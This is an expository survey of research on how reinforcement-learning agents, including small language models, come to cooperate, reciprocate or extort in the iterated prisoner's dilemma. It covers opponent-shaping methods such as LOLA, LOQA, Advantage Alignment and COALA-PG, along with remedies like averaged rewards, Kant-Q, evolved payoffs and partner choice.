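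The ordinary learner lowers its probabilities of cooperating after the other agent cooperates and after it defects at the same rate, moving towards always defecting. If η is above about 0.07, LOLA raises the first probability and lowers the second, moving towards tit-for-tat. With a smaller η, it still lowers both.

### The original results

The 2017 experiments used T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, with γ = 0.96. As with the standard payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift would not be a fixed point for Q-learners here, so defection by ordinary learners in this game is weak evidence that they would defect in games with less temptation.

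Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind of learner. With exact gradients, ordinary learners earned an average of −1.98 per round, close to permanent mutual defection, while LOLA learners earned −1.06, close to permanent cooperation. When the learners had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, ordinary learners again averaged −1.98 and LOLA learners averaged −1.17. Foerster and colleagues classed 81% of the LOLA learners with exact gradients as playing tit-for-tat, and 66% of those with sampled gradients. They report about 20% for ordinary learners, but if a fifth of those pairs had cooperated through tit-for-tat, their average payoff would have been about −1.8 rather than −1.98.

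Another experiment paired different learning rules, including a second-order version of LOLA that assumes its opponent uses LOLA. Each entry is the average payoff of the learner named in the first column.

| | Against an ordinary learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |

Switching from ordinary learning to LOLA increases an agent's payoff against all three opponents. In a mixed pair, the LOLA learner earns more than its opponent, but the ordinary learner also earns more than it would against another ordinary learner. LOLA also had the highest average payoff in a tournament against several older learning algorithms, including Q-learning.

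Tit-for-tat is a surprising outcome, because patient Q-learners that face it learn to cooperate unconditionally and stop punishing defection. LOLA's added term works against this loss of punishment, because punishing defection keeps cooperation profitable for the other player.

### Two related approaches

The idea of anticipating an opponent's learning is older than LOLA. 't Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré (2005) argued in *Learning from induced changes in opponent (re)actions in multi-agent games* that a learner should estimate how its actions change the opponent's strategy.

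Researchers at CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, designed a learner that tracks how often the opponent cooperates after each outcome, compares this with its estimate from ten rounds earlier, and extrapolates the trend. It then looks four rounds ahead and shifts its strategy towards the action with the highest expected payoff.

't Hoen and colleagues used payoffs that, multiplied by 10, were T = 5, R = 3.5, P = 1 and S = 0, halfway between the standard and milder examples. Two learners that forecast each other's changes came to cooperate, apart from occasional exploration. When the researchers removed only the forecast, the learners moved to full defection. This is good evidence that the forecast produced the cooperation, because the rest of the algorithm stayed the same. The researchers describe the learned strategy as tit-for-tat, but the version they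 print cooperates after mutual defection, as win-stay, lose-shift does.

*Learning through Probing* (Anastassacos and Musolesi, 2018) uses a different method from LOLA, in which each agent has two parts, a probe and a player. The probes play each other and update after every interaction, so they record how the opponent's behaviour changes after an action. The method replaces the reward for that action with a weighted sum of rewards over five successive updates, and the player learns from these adjusted rewards by Q-learning. Each reward in the sum has w times the weight of the one before it, and w = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning.

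With the standard payoffs and γ = 0.99, pairs learned to cooperate when w was above about 0.7, and defected at 0.5 and below. Ordinary Q-learners defected every time. Hyper-Q learners, which predict the opponent's next action, turned to defection even faster. As the opponent defects more often, predicting its next action more accurately gives the learner more reason to defect. The experiments did not test whether the cooperating pairs would punish a defection, so they do not show that the cooperation was reciprocal.

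### Problems with LOLA's assumptions

LOLA needs the other player's parameters to calculate its added term, but a competitor would normally keep these private, so Foerster and colleagues also tested a version in which each agent estimates them from the other's actions. They used the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Agents with access to each other's parameters chose coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents that estimated them. Ordinary policy-gradient learners collected coins regardless of colour.

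*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) describes three successors to LOLA that address its other weaknesses. One weakness is that LOLA's behaviour depends on how a strategy is written as numbers. For example, a program can store a probability directly or as log-odds, and a step of the same size changes the strategy by a different amount in each case. POLA, one of the successors, avoids this by penalising changes in the strategy itself rather than in its parameters.

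LOLA is also inconsistent when both players use it, since each assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. Second-order LOLA correctly models a LOLA opponent, but two second-order learners would again be wrong about each other. COLA instead searches for update rules that remain consistent when both players shape each other. SOS combines LOLA with a more stable rule with stronger convergence guarantees. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) argue in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that LOLA's refinements still share its main limitations, including the need to know the opponent's learning rule and to estimate noisy higher-order derivatives.

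### Influencing the other player's Q-values

LOQA assumes that the opponent chooses actions by applying the softmax rule to its Q-values, so it doesn't simulate the opponent's learning step. Those Q-values depend on the agent's strategy, because they measure what the opponent can expect to earn against it. If the agent defects more often after the opponent defects, the opponent's value for defection falls and the opponent should defect less. The agent estimates this effect from recorded games and adds it to its ordinary gradient. The published algorithm uses the opponent's actual Q-values, but Aghajohari and colleagues point out that an agent could use its own estimate of them instead.

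In 50-round games with the payoffs used to test LOLA, a LOQA agent learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. In the version of the Coin Game used to test LOQA, two LOQA agents earned an average of 0.30, compared with 0.35 for two agents that always cooperate. Against an agent that always defects, a LOQA agent earned −0.05, about the same as POLA's −0.03. LOQA needed two hours of training to reach these results, and POLA needed eight. Cooperating and retaliating take more moves on larger grids. Every LOQA run met a strict standard for both cooperation and resistance to exploitation on grids up to 6 × 6, but no run of POLA, or of another method called M-FOS, met it on any grid larger than 3 × 3.

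These agents trained in self-play, against current and earlier versions of themselves, so they were not two separate learners. Aghajohari and colleagues also trained LOQA without self-play in the Coin Game and found only slightly less cooperation. A more serious problem is that, in the prisoner's dilemma, the agents gradually became less likely to retaliate once almost every training game consisted of mutual cooperation. Reciprocity can therefore weaken when opponents rarely defect, even in an algorithm designed to produce it.

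### Aligning advantages

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a change in one quantity. An action's advantage is the difference between the payoff it is expected to bring and the average for that situation. Ordinary policy-gradient learners make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces A's advantage in the current round with

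A's current advantage + βγ · (A's past advantages, discounted and summed) · (B's current advantage)

where β reflects how strongly B's choices respond to its Q-values. Suppose cooperation has a current advantage of −1 for A and +1 for B, and βγ = 0.9. If B has treated A better than expected and A's past advantages add up to 2, the result is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1 = 0.8, so A becomes more likely to cooperate. If the past advantages add up to −2, the result is −2.8 and A becomes less likely to cooperate. The rule therefore makes A's response depend on how the interaction has gone so far.

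Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's extra term has the same form apart from a scaling factor, and that LOLA's can be written similarly under a technical condition on the parameters. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for larger groups, which adds one such product for each other player.

In 16-round games with γ = 0.9, Advantage Alignment agents learned a strategy that, averaged over ten training runs, resembled tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also tested a negotiation game in which two agents bid for items that they value differently. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, bid high for everything and earned little against each other. PPO agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated with each other, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with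 each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always bid high.

Advantage Alignment agents also played a game in which seven agents harvest apples that stop growing back if the group takes too many. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit the others scores 1, the best Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.63. None of the other algorithms scored above 0.94.

According to another of their proofs, the added term is zero when the players are in a Nash equilibrium. The method therefore doesn't disturb a cooperative equilibrium. But permanent mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium too, so when both agents always defect, the term doesn't push them towards cooperation.

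### From shaping to extortion

An agent that can influence what another learns may use that influence to take a larger share of the payoffs. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which make cooperation the other player's best reply but keep most of the gains for the player using them. With the standard payoffs, A could cooperate with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD and 7/26 after DC, and never after DD. Both players eventually earn 1 per round if B always defects, but if B always cooperates, B averages 1.91 and A averages 3.73. An ordinary learner in B's position therefore learns to cooperate with a player that regularly defects against it.

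In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues studied how extortion can lead to cooperation. They used LOLA's payoffs with 2 added to each. In their algorithm, COALA-PG, an agent plays a series of games against a learner that updates after each game. The agent can condition its actions on the series so far, and it updates only at the end, to increase its total payoff. If its defections in one game teach the other player to defect in the next, its total falls. The agent can therefore learn to influence the other player without seeing that player's parameters or knowing its learning rule.

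Ordinary learners usually base each update on many games played in parallel, so a single action has only a small effect on what they learn. COALA-PG corrects for this by adding up the small effects and averaging later payoffs over all the parallel games. M-FOS also learns from a series of games but gives the current game too much weight, and agents trained with it defected in the same experiment.

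The learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues learned to extort ordinary learners, even when the agents started out always defecting. When two agents that had learned to extort then trained against each other, both became cooperative. The extortion strategy above illustrates why, since two players who use it eventually defect on each other forever and earn 1 each. But each still rewards the other for cooperating, so each can earn more by cooperating more often.

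Groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. When the group also contained ordinary learners, the learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other while still extorting the ordinary ones. Training against ordinary learners taught them that their behaviour changes what others learn, and training against each other moved them from extortion to cooperation.

Meulemans and colleagues use the same two influences to explain when LOLA works. If a LOLA agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, its model of the opponent stays close to the real opponent, which is also a shaping agent, and the pair learns to cooperate. If it looks 20 steps ahead, it mainly learns to shape an ordinary learner, which its real opponent is not. Two such agents try to extort each other and earn little, although neither always defects. Adding a gradient term for the opponent's current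 strategy improved their payoffs.

Ordinary learners can still be exploited. In a game where two agents share the work of cleaning a river, COALA-PG agents got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning, but the ordinary learners earned more than they did against agents trained with the earlier methods.

### Training language models in the repeated game

Language models start with knowledge of games and social behaviour from their training text, which might lead them to cooperate where an untrained learner wouldn't. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested this by training two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, independently with PPO. Each copy received a description of the game and the two previous actions, and answered with a single token for cooperation or defection. Training episodes lasted 20 rounds, and the experiment was repeated with five random seeds. The pairs converged to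 mutual defection and earned 1 per round in test games.

The researchers then made one agent a shaper. Its prompt also included how often each outcome had occurred in earlier episodes, and it updated only after five episodes, while its opponent updated after each one. The shaper learned to steer its opponent into an outcome that the shaper could exploit. In a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, shaping instead raised the agents' combined payoff. Influencing another model's learning can therefore help or harm that model, depending on the payoffs.

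*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard multi-agent reinforcement learning consistently drove models towards greedy policies across several model families and social dilemmas. Models trained with a version of Advantage Alignment adapted for language models instead learned to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors. They also withstood agents trained to exploit them, which is a harder test than facing a player that always defects.

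### Inferring the other player's strategy during a game

A neural network that receives the full history of a game can adapt to its opponent during play without changing its parameters, an ability known as in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used this ability to produce cooperation without an explicit model of the other agent's learning. They trained one group of agents as independent learners with A2C, a standard actor–critic algorithm.

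Each game lasted 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one player with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced and had to infer it from the opponent's actions. Across ten random seeds, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. So did agents trained with a second algorithm, Predictive Policy Improvement, in which a network learns to predict actions and rewards and then favours the actions with the highest predicted payoffs.

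Weis and colleagues changed the training in two ways to find the cause. When the learning agents trained only against each other, they ended in mutual defection. They also defected when they still met the fixed players but were told at the start who each opponent was, so mixing in fixed players is not enough to prevent mutual defection. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can use a separate strategy for that case, and its games against the fixed players need not affect how it treats other learners.

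Weis and colleagues traced the process in stages with the second algorithm. An agent trained only against the random fixed players learned to identify an opponent's strategy and adopt the best reply within a single game. They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to its opponent during a game can be led into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extorting agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative, first within individual games and then across training. This is the same path from extortion to cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues found, but here each agent adapts quickly during a game and slowly through updates to its parameters. The frozen agent's losses show that adapting well to fixed opponents doesn't protect an agent from one that has learned to exploit its adaptation.

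Anastassacos and Musolesi had already found that two ordinary Q-learners that defected when trained alone learned to cooperate consistently after six fixed tit-for-tat players joined the pool of possible opponents. Most opponents in that experiment rewarded cooperation and punished defection directly. The random players in the experiment by Weis and colleagues are on average no more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, so most of them give an agent little reason to cooperate. The cooperation in this second experiment must come mainly from how the learning agents respond to each other.

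## What other changes restore reciprocity?

Learning-aware methods produce reciprocity by taking the other agent's learning into account. Other remedies change the rewards, the learning rule or the choice of opponent. Several make cooperation common, but trained agents that cooperate with each other may do so unconditionally, in which case a defector could exploit them.

### A test for reciprocity

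One way to test whether a trained agent reciprocates is to switch off its learning and exploration and pair it with a scripted player that cooperates for a while, defects for ten rounds, and then cooperates again. A reciprocating agent stops cooperating during the ten rounds, and a forgiving one resumes afterwards. The table shows what five strategies earn during the ten rounds of defection under the standard payoffs.

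| Strategy | Rounds of cooperation | Agent earns | Script earns | Cooperates again afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10 | 0 | 50 | Never stopped |
| Always defect | 0 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 9 | 14 | No |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 5 | 30 | Yes, at once |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 9 | 14 | Yes, after one round |

Grim trigger reciprocates but doesn't forgive. Win-stay, lose-shift resumes cooperation here only because the script defects an even number of times (ten). After an odd number of defections, it would defect just as the script returned to cooperation, earn 5, and keep defecting for as long as the script cooperated. Two win-stay, lose-shift players avoid this problem because they both punish in the same round.

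Learning has to be off during the test because a learner that keeps losing may change even an unconditional policy. Some rules don't separate learning from playing, so the test has to run with learning on. In that case, the number of rounds the agent takes to respond matters as much as whether it responds.

### Rewarding the average

The simplest change to the rewards is to give each agent the average of both payoffs. With the standard payoffs, both agents then receive 3 for mutual cooperation, 2.5 if only one defects and 1 for mutual defection. Cooperating adds 0.5 to an agent's reward if the other cooperates and 1.5 if the other defects, so cooperation is dominant. With the milder payoffs, cooperating adds 1.5 in both cases.

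Agents can favor cooperation without weighting both payoffs equally. Suppose an agent's reward gives weight w to the other's payoff and 1 − w to its own. Cooperating with a cooperator is better if w > (T − R)/(T − S), and cooperating with a defector is better if w > (P − S)/(T − S). With the standard payoffs, these thresholds are 0.4 and 0.2. If w is between them, an agent does best to defect on a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, which is the opposite of reciprocity. With the milder payoffs, both thresholds are 0.2, so there is no such range.

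In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment with the standard payoffs, Q-learners that received averaged rewards learned to always cooperate in all five runs, unlike the ordinary learners.

This cooperation fails the test, and further learning wouldn't correct it. Against a permanent defector at γ = 0.9, an agent with averaged rewards values cooperation at 25 and defection at 23.5. These values are correct for the rewards it receives, so it keeps cooperating while its owner collects 0 per round and the defector's owner collects 5.

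Averaging requires each agent to know the other's payoff, and somebody has to impose the rule on both because selfish owners wouldn't choose it. If the other agent uses averaged rewards and always cooperates, an owner earns 3 per round with averaged rewards and 5 with ordinary ones, under which its agent learns to defect. If the other agent always defects, the owner earns 0 with averaged rewards and 1 with ordinary ones. The choice of reward is thus another prisoner's dilemma with the same four payoffs. Averaging works where one organisation controls both agents and cares about their total payoff.

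### Learning only from matching actions

Bharadwaj and colleagues propose Kant-Q, an algorithm that aims for what John Roemer calls a Kantian equilibrium, in which each player takes the action it would want everyone to take. An agent doesn't need to see the other's payoff. After each round, it observes the state, its own reward and a bit that indicates whether all agents chose the same action. It updates its Q-table only if they did.

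In the prisoner's dilemma, this filter removes every round that pays T or S. Each agent therefore learns only from joint cooperation, which pays 3, and joint defection, which pays 1. At γ = 0.9, its Q-values in every state approach 30 for cooperation and 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 for defection. Shared-table self-play without exploration has the same effect, but Kant-Q's agents have separate tables with different random starting values and can explore independently.

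The filter also removes the effect of non-stationarity on the Q-values. The other agent's behaviour determines how often an agent updates, but not what it learns from each update, because a matching action always leads to the same expected reward and next state. Bharadwaj and colleagues could therefore use standard results on single-agent Q-learning to prove that all agents' tables converge to the same values. By the end of the experiment, the error was below 0.002 in every run, and all agents had learned to always cooperate.

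Five runs can illustrate a proven result, but they are weak evidence about ordinary Q-learning. If each run had a one-in-five chance of ending in cooperation, all five would still end in defection about a third of the time. The high exploration rate also meant that the ordinary learners had no reciprocal fixed point to converge to.

Kant-Q's target in this game is unconditional cooperation, not reciprocity. A trained agent that meets a permanent defector keeps cooperating even if it continues to learn. It doesn't update on rounds in which it cooperates alone, because the actions don't match. When it explores and defects, the actions match, but the new estimate for defection is 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, the same as before. An ordinary Q-learner would lower its estimate for cooperation because cooperating was earning 0.

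Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that Kant-Q doesn't detect or punish defectors. They suggest testing whether the other agents use the same reasoning, and playing a best reply if they don't. They also point out that Kant-Q's table has entries only for everyone taking the same action, so it can't represent tit-for-tat, which may prescribe different actions to two players after the same round. Another algorithm they discuss, Foolproof Cooperative Learning, does retaliate, but it needs values for all combinations of actions and an exploration seed that the agents communicate to each other.

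Large groups need more coordination, because independent explorers rarely all choose the same action. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this in a simulated fishery in which a lake collapses if the agents overfish it. When five Kant-Q agents explored independently, the lake lasted 5.4 months on average and each agent caught 50 tons. When they used a common random seed to explore together, the lake lasted the full 12 months and each agent caught 120 tons. Two hundred agents with a common seed did equally well. Averaged rewards worked almost as well for five agents at ε = 0.1, who caught 113 tons each on average, though the catch was unequal. With 200 agents, averaged rewards failed and the lake collapsed in the first month.

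Kant-Q therefore suits a group of identical agents under one owner. An owner who expects other owners to use Kant-Q would do better with an agent that defects.

### Evolved payoffs

An older approach keeps the prisoner's dilemma but changes the sizes of its payoffs. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma: Fast Cooperation through Evolved Payoffs* (Vassiliades and Christodoulou, 2010) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for payoffs that make two Q-learners cooperate quickly. Each candidate set of payoffs had to keep the game a valid iterated prisoner's dilemma. Its score was the share of mutual cooperation minus the share of all other outcomes, averaged over 30 games of 1,000 rounds. The learners had separate Q-tables and one round of memory, with the learning rate α and discount factor γ both set to 0.9.

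With the standard payoffs, the probability of mutual cooperation reached only 0.12. The search arrived at T = 6.37, R = 3.01, P = −41.04 and S = −44.05, and with these payoffs it came close to 1. (Vassiliades and Christodoulou report that the learners of Sandholm and Crites cooperated in half of the final rounds after 62.5 million rounds of play.)

The evolved game gives players little temptation to defect. When its payoffs are rescaled so that T is 5 and S is 0, R is 4.67 and P is 0.30. The gain from defecting on a cooperator, T − R, is then only 8% of R − P, the loss from a round of mutual defection, compared with 100% in the standard game, so a single round of punishment easily deters it. Evolution thus produced the kind of game in which unmodified Q-learners are known to cooperate.

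The size of the payoffs mattered too, because the learners used softmax exploration at a temperature that never fell below 1. At a temperature of 1, an agent whose Q-values differ by 1 still picks the worse action 27% of the time. When both agents always defect, the Q-values differ by P − S, which is 1 in the standard game and about 3 in the evolved one, where an agent therefore tries cooperation about 5% of the time. When both play win-stay, lose-shift in the evolved game, the difference after mutual cooperation is about 36, so they practically never try defection. Pairs therefore keep experimenting while they defect but stop once they cooperate. When Vassiliades and Christodoulou limited payoffs to between −1 and 1, the best ones produced mutual cooperation only 52% of the time, compared with about 96% for payoffs between −32 and 32.

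Negative payoffs also helped. The best set of payoffs between −3 and 2 gave 77% mutual cooperation, compared with 59% for the best set between 1 and 6, a range of the same width. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change which strategies are equilibria, so this difference must come from the learning process. For example, if the Q-values start at zero, negative payoffs make those starting values optimistic.

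Vassiliades and Christodoulou didn't test the trained agents against a defector. Unlike averaged rewards, the evolved payoffs give an agent a reason to withdraw cooperation, since P is still higher than S. But the learned strategy may punish too mildly when the agents' owners are paid according to the standard payoffs. If an agent learns win-stay, lose-shift, an opponent gains by always defecting, and the agent's owner averages 0.5 per round. A designer also has to give both agents the new rewards, and a selfish owner would want proof that the other agent had them before accepting.

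### Targets that fall

Aspiration-based learners don't estimate the value of each action. They keep a target, called an aspiration level, and repeat any action that meets it. Crandall (2005), in *Learning Successful Strategies in Repeated General-Sum Games*, analyses a version by Stimpson and Goodrich called the S-Algorithm. If the last payoff was at least as high as the target h, the agent repeats its action. Otherwise it picks an action at random, possibly the same one again. It then moves the target towards the payoff r it has just received:

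h ← λh + (1 − λ)r

A λ close to 1 makes the target move slowly. The target has to start high, for instance at the highest payoff the agent saw during a trial period.

With the standard payoffs, two agents that both start with a target of 5 are rarely satisfied at the same time, so their play is largely random and their targets fall. Once both targets are between 1 and 3, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both agents. A lone defector is satisfied, but the cooperator gets 0 and soon changes its action. Mutual defection gives each agent 1 and satisfies neither. Once both happen to cooperate, they keep cooperating forever.

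If an agent's target falls to 1 before the pair reaches mutual cooperation, the agent is then content to defect. After a round of mutual defection, the pair needs eight rounds on average to reach mutual cooperation. At λ = 0.99, a target takes at least 110 rounds to fall from 3 to 1, even if the agent earns nothing in that time, and the chance that the pair won't reach mutual cooperation in 110 rounds is about one in 300,000. At λ = 0.9, a target can fall that far in 11 rounds.

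Crandall proves a general version of this argument. In every two-player game with a finite payoff table, there are starting targets from which two such agents settle on a nearly efficient outcome, meaning that no other cell of the table would give both of them appreciably more. The probability of this approaches 1 as λ approaches 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player exploiting the other is also efficient, but agents with targets above 1 can't settle on it because the exploited agent is never satisfied with a payoff of 0.

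Karandikar and colleagues obtained a related result in 1998 for a set of games that includes both the standard and the milder payoffs. Their agents' targets also shift at random occasionally, so a pair can escape mutual defection. If λ is close enough to 1, the pair spends almost all its time in mutual cooperation.

Against a persistent defector, an agent with a target of 3 and λ = 0.99 plays at random for about 160 rounds, until its target has fallen to 1, and then settles on defection. At λ = 0.9 this takes about 15 rounds, so the slow adjustment that makes cooperation reliable also makes the agent slow to protect itself. If the defector later starts to cooperate unconditionally, the agent keeps defecting, because defection now earns 5, which is always enough to meet its target.

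The slow response can also make defection profitable. If the other player defects permanently against a cooperating agent with λ = 0.99, the defector earns 5 in the first round and an average of 3 per round while the agent plays at random. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the defector's discounted total is about 32, compared with 30 for cooperating under the standard payoffs and 40 under the milder ones. The agent's response therefore deters such a player only in the milder game.

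An aspiration-based agent needs less information than any other learner in this section, since it observes only its own actions and payoffs. A selfish owner who cares about the long-run average payoff could reasonably adopt it. It is likely to earn 3 per round when paired with another agent of the same kind, and it eventually earns 1 per round against a defector. Its main drawback is the time it spends being exploited. Crandall also notes that these agents often fail to find the best reply to an opponent that doesn't learn.

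### Unequal learning rates

Ordinary selfish learners can also reach reciprocity if they belong to a large population and learn at different speeds. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 agents, each playing the repeated game with all the others. Each agent cooperated with probability p after the other player cooperated and with probability q after the other player defected. After each set of games, every agent moved both probabilities in the direction that most increased its average payoff. Cooperating cost c = 0.5 and gave the other player b = 1. Compared with mutual cooperation, a player therefore earned 0.5 more by defecting on a cooperator and 0.5 less under mutual defection. These two differences are also equal in the standard game.

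When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting. When the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat. This strategy almost always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and in this case it also cooperated after about half of all defections.

Let r = p − q be the amount by which an opponent's cooperation depends on the agent's. Cooperating in one more round loses the agent c and gains it b × r on average through the opponent's later cooperation. Cooperating more is therefore worthwhile only if r is above c/b, which is 0.5 here. In a population with random strategies, r averages zero, so all agents start to lower both p and q.

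Fast learners soon defect almost all the time, while slow learners still have much of their initial p and q. Because most opponents now defect, the slow learners rarely use p and gain almost nothing from lowering it. In a population of pure defectors, their q falls 999 times as fast as their p. They therefore stop forgiving defection but would still return cooperation, much like tit-for-tat players. If there are enough of them, cooperating becomes profitable for the fast learners too, and p rises throughout the population.

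Wolfe and Plotkin checked this explanation by changing the learning rates at the point where all agents had stopped forgiving. They found that the outcome depended on how much reciprocity had survived until then. A population that had reached this point with unequal rates still became cooperative when they gave every agent the same, sufficiently low rate, and a population that had reached it with equal rates still ended in defection when they made the rates unequal.

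Unequal rates also helped cooperation recover after random disturbances to generous tit-for-tat. Populations with unequal rates returned to full reciprocity in all 500 simulations, while those with equal rates never did.

Generous tit-for-tat barely passes both parts of the test. It cooperates with a persistent defector about half the time, so the defector earns 0.5 per round, the same as it would from mutual cooperation. The generous player earns −0.25 per round, when it could have earned 0 by always defecting.

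The result may not hold for two Q-learners. These agents' updates use the exact effect of every small change in strategy on their payoff against the whole population, which is far more information than a Q-learner has. Outcomes were mixed in populations of ten and became predictable only in large ones. Small random disturbances to learning also led large populations with equal rates to cooperation, but an isolated pair with the same disturbances still defected.

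No central authority has to change the agents' rewards, but some agents have to learn slowly. At the start, every agent gains by lowering p and q, so a slow learner earns less than a fast one would. The later cooperation benefits everyone, and in a large population one agent's learning rate hardly affects whether it happens. An agent's selfish owner would therefore prefer a fast learner and leave others to preserve reciprocity. Wolfe and Plotkin's model doesn't include this choice because it treats each agent's learning rate as fixed.

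### Building tit-for-tat from two policies

A designer can also train cooperative and defecting policies separately and write the rule for switching between them by hand. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) did this in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Their method is meant for games in which cooperation takes a long series of moves, so an agent can't just copy the other player's last action.

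The designer first trains two copies of an agent to maximise the sum of their rewards, which yields a cooperative policy, and then trains two other copies, each on its own reward, which yields a defecting policy. The finished agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever the other player's move differs from the one that policy would have made, the agent estimates how much the other player gained by the change and adds this to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for long enough to cancel the gain, then returns to cooperation.

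In the prisoner's dilemma, the two policies are always cooperate and always defect. With the standard payoffs, a defection gains 2. At γ = 0.9, the defector loses only 1.8 from one round of punishment, which is too little to deter it, but loses 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42 from two rounds. Against an agent that punishes each defection for two rounds, a permanent defector earns 5, 1 and 1 in a repeating cycle, for a discounted total of 24.8, compared with 30 for cooperating. With the milder payoffs, one round of punishment is enough.

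This agent passes both parts of the test. It cooperates with a persistent defector only every third round, and resumes cooperation once the punishment is over. But the designer built in the reciprocity, so the method doesn't show that independent learners would discover it. The designer must also control both players during training and have a good estimate of the other player's rewards. During play, the agent has to observe the other player's moves but doesn't need to control that player.

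A selfish owner has good reason to use an agent that reciprocates if the opponent can learn, because patient Q-learners come to cooperate with tit-for-tat. If the opponent always cooperates, the owner would earn more from an agent that defects.

### Choosing a partner

In a group, an agent can also respond to defection by playing with another agent. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) studied 32 agents, each with its own deep Q-network. The payoffs were T = 0.3, R = 0.2, P = −0.2 and S = −0.3, so the temptation to defect, T − R, was low, at a quarter of R − P. Before each game, an agent saw its opponent's last action, which could have been against a different player. It didn't see its own last action, which made it harder to connect a defection with the retaliation that followed.

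Son and colleagues first assigned opponents at random from each agent's neighbours in a network. Agents with many neighbours mostly defected. In one type of random network, most runs ended in complete mutual defection when more than about a fifth of all possible links existed. Defection was also more common when the average path between two agents was short, even with the same number of links.

Son and colleagues compare the effect of having many neighbours to that of a lower discount factor. An agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same opponent again soon, so it has less to gain from that opponent's future cooperation. They also argue that short paths through the network let defection spread faster.

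In a second experiment, every agent could choose its partner from all 31 others, using a separate network that learned from the payoffs of the games it had arranged. Mutual cooperation spread within the first 50,000 rounds and lasted. Agents tended to choose partners that had cooperated, and defectors often met retaliation. Cooperation spread more slowly when agents saw the last five or ten actions instead of one, because defectors could then tell which players retaliate and picked unconditional cooperators instead.

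With one past action visible, agents that also knew their opponent's identity cooperated much less, and mutual cooperation fell below 30% of games, averaged over 20 runs. Son and colleagues attribute this to cooperators having more to learn, since a defector only has to learn to exploit one victim, while a popular cooperator has to learn separately to retaliate against each defector that chooses it. With five or ten past actions visible, mutual cooperation was above 50%, and the difference from agents without identity information was no longer statistically significant.

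Partner choice only partly replaces retaliation in this design, because an agent can't refuse to play with another agent that chooses it. It can avoid choosing a defector, but if a defector chooses it, it has to defect in return to protect itself. Son and colleagues describe agents that do this, but they didn't run a scripted test on individual trained agents.

Owners would need little persuasion to use partner choice, because the agents keep their own selfish rewards and each benefits directly from finding cooperative partners. But it requires a reliable record of everyone's past actions and somebody to run a system for arranging games. It also requires alternative partners, so it can't help two learners that can only play each other.
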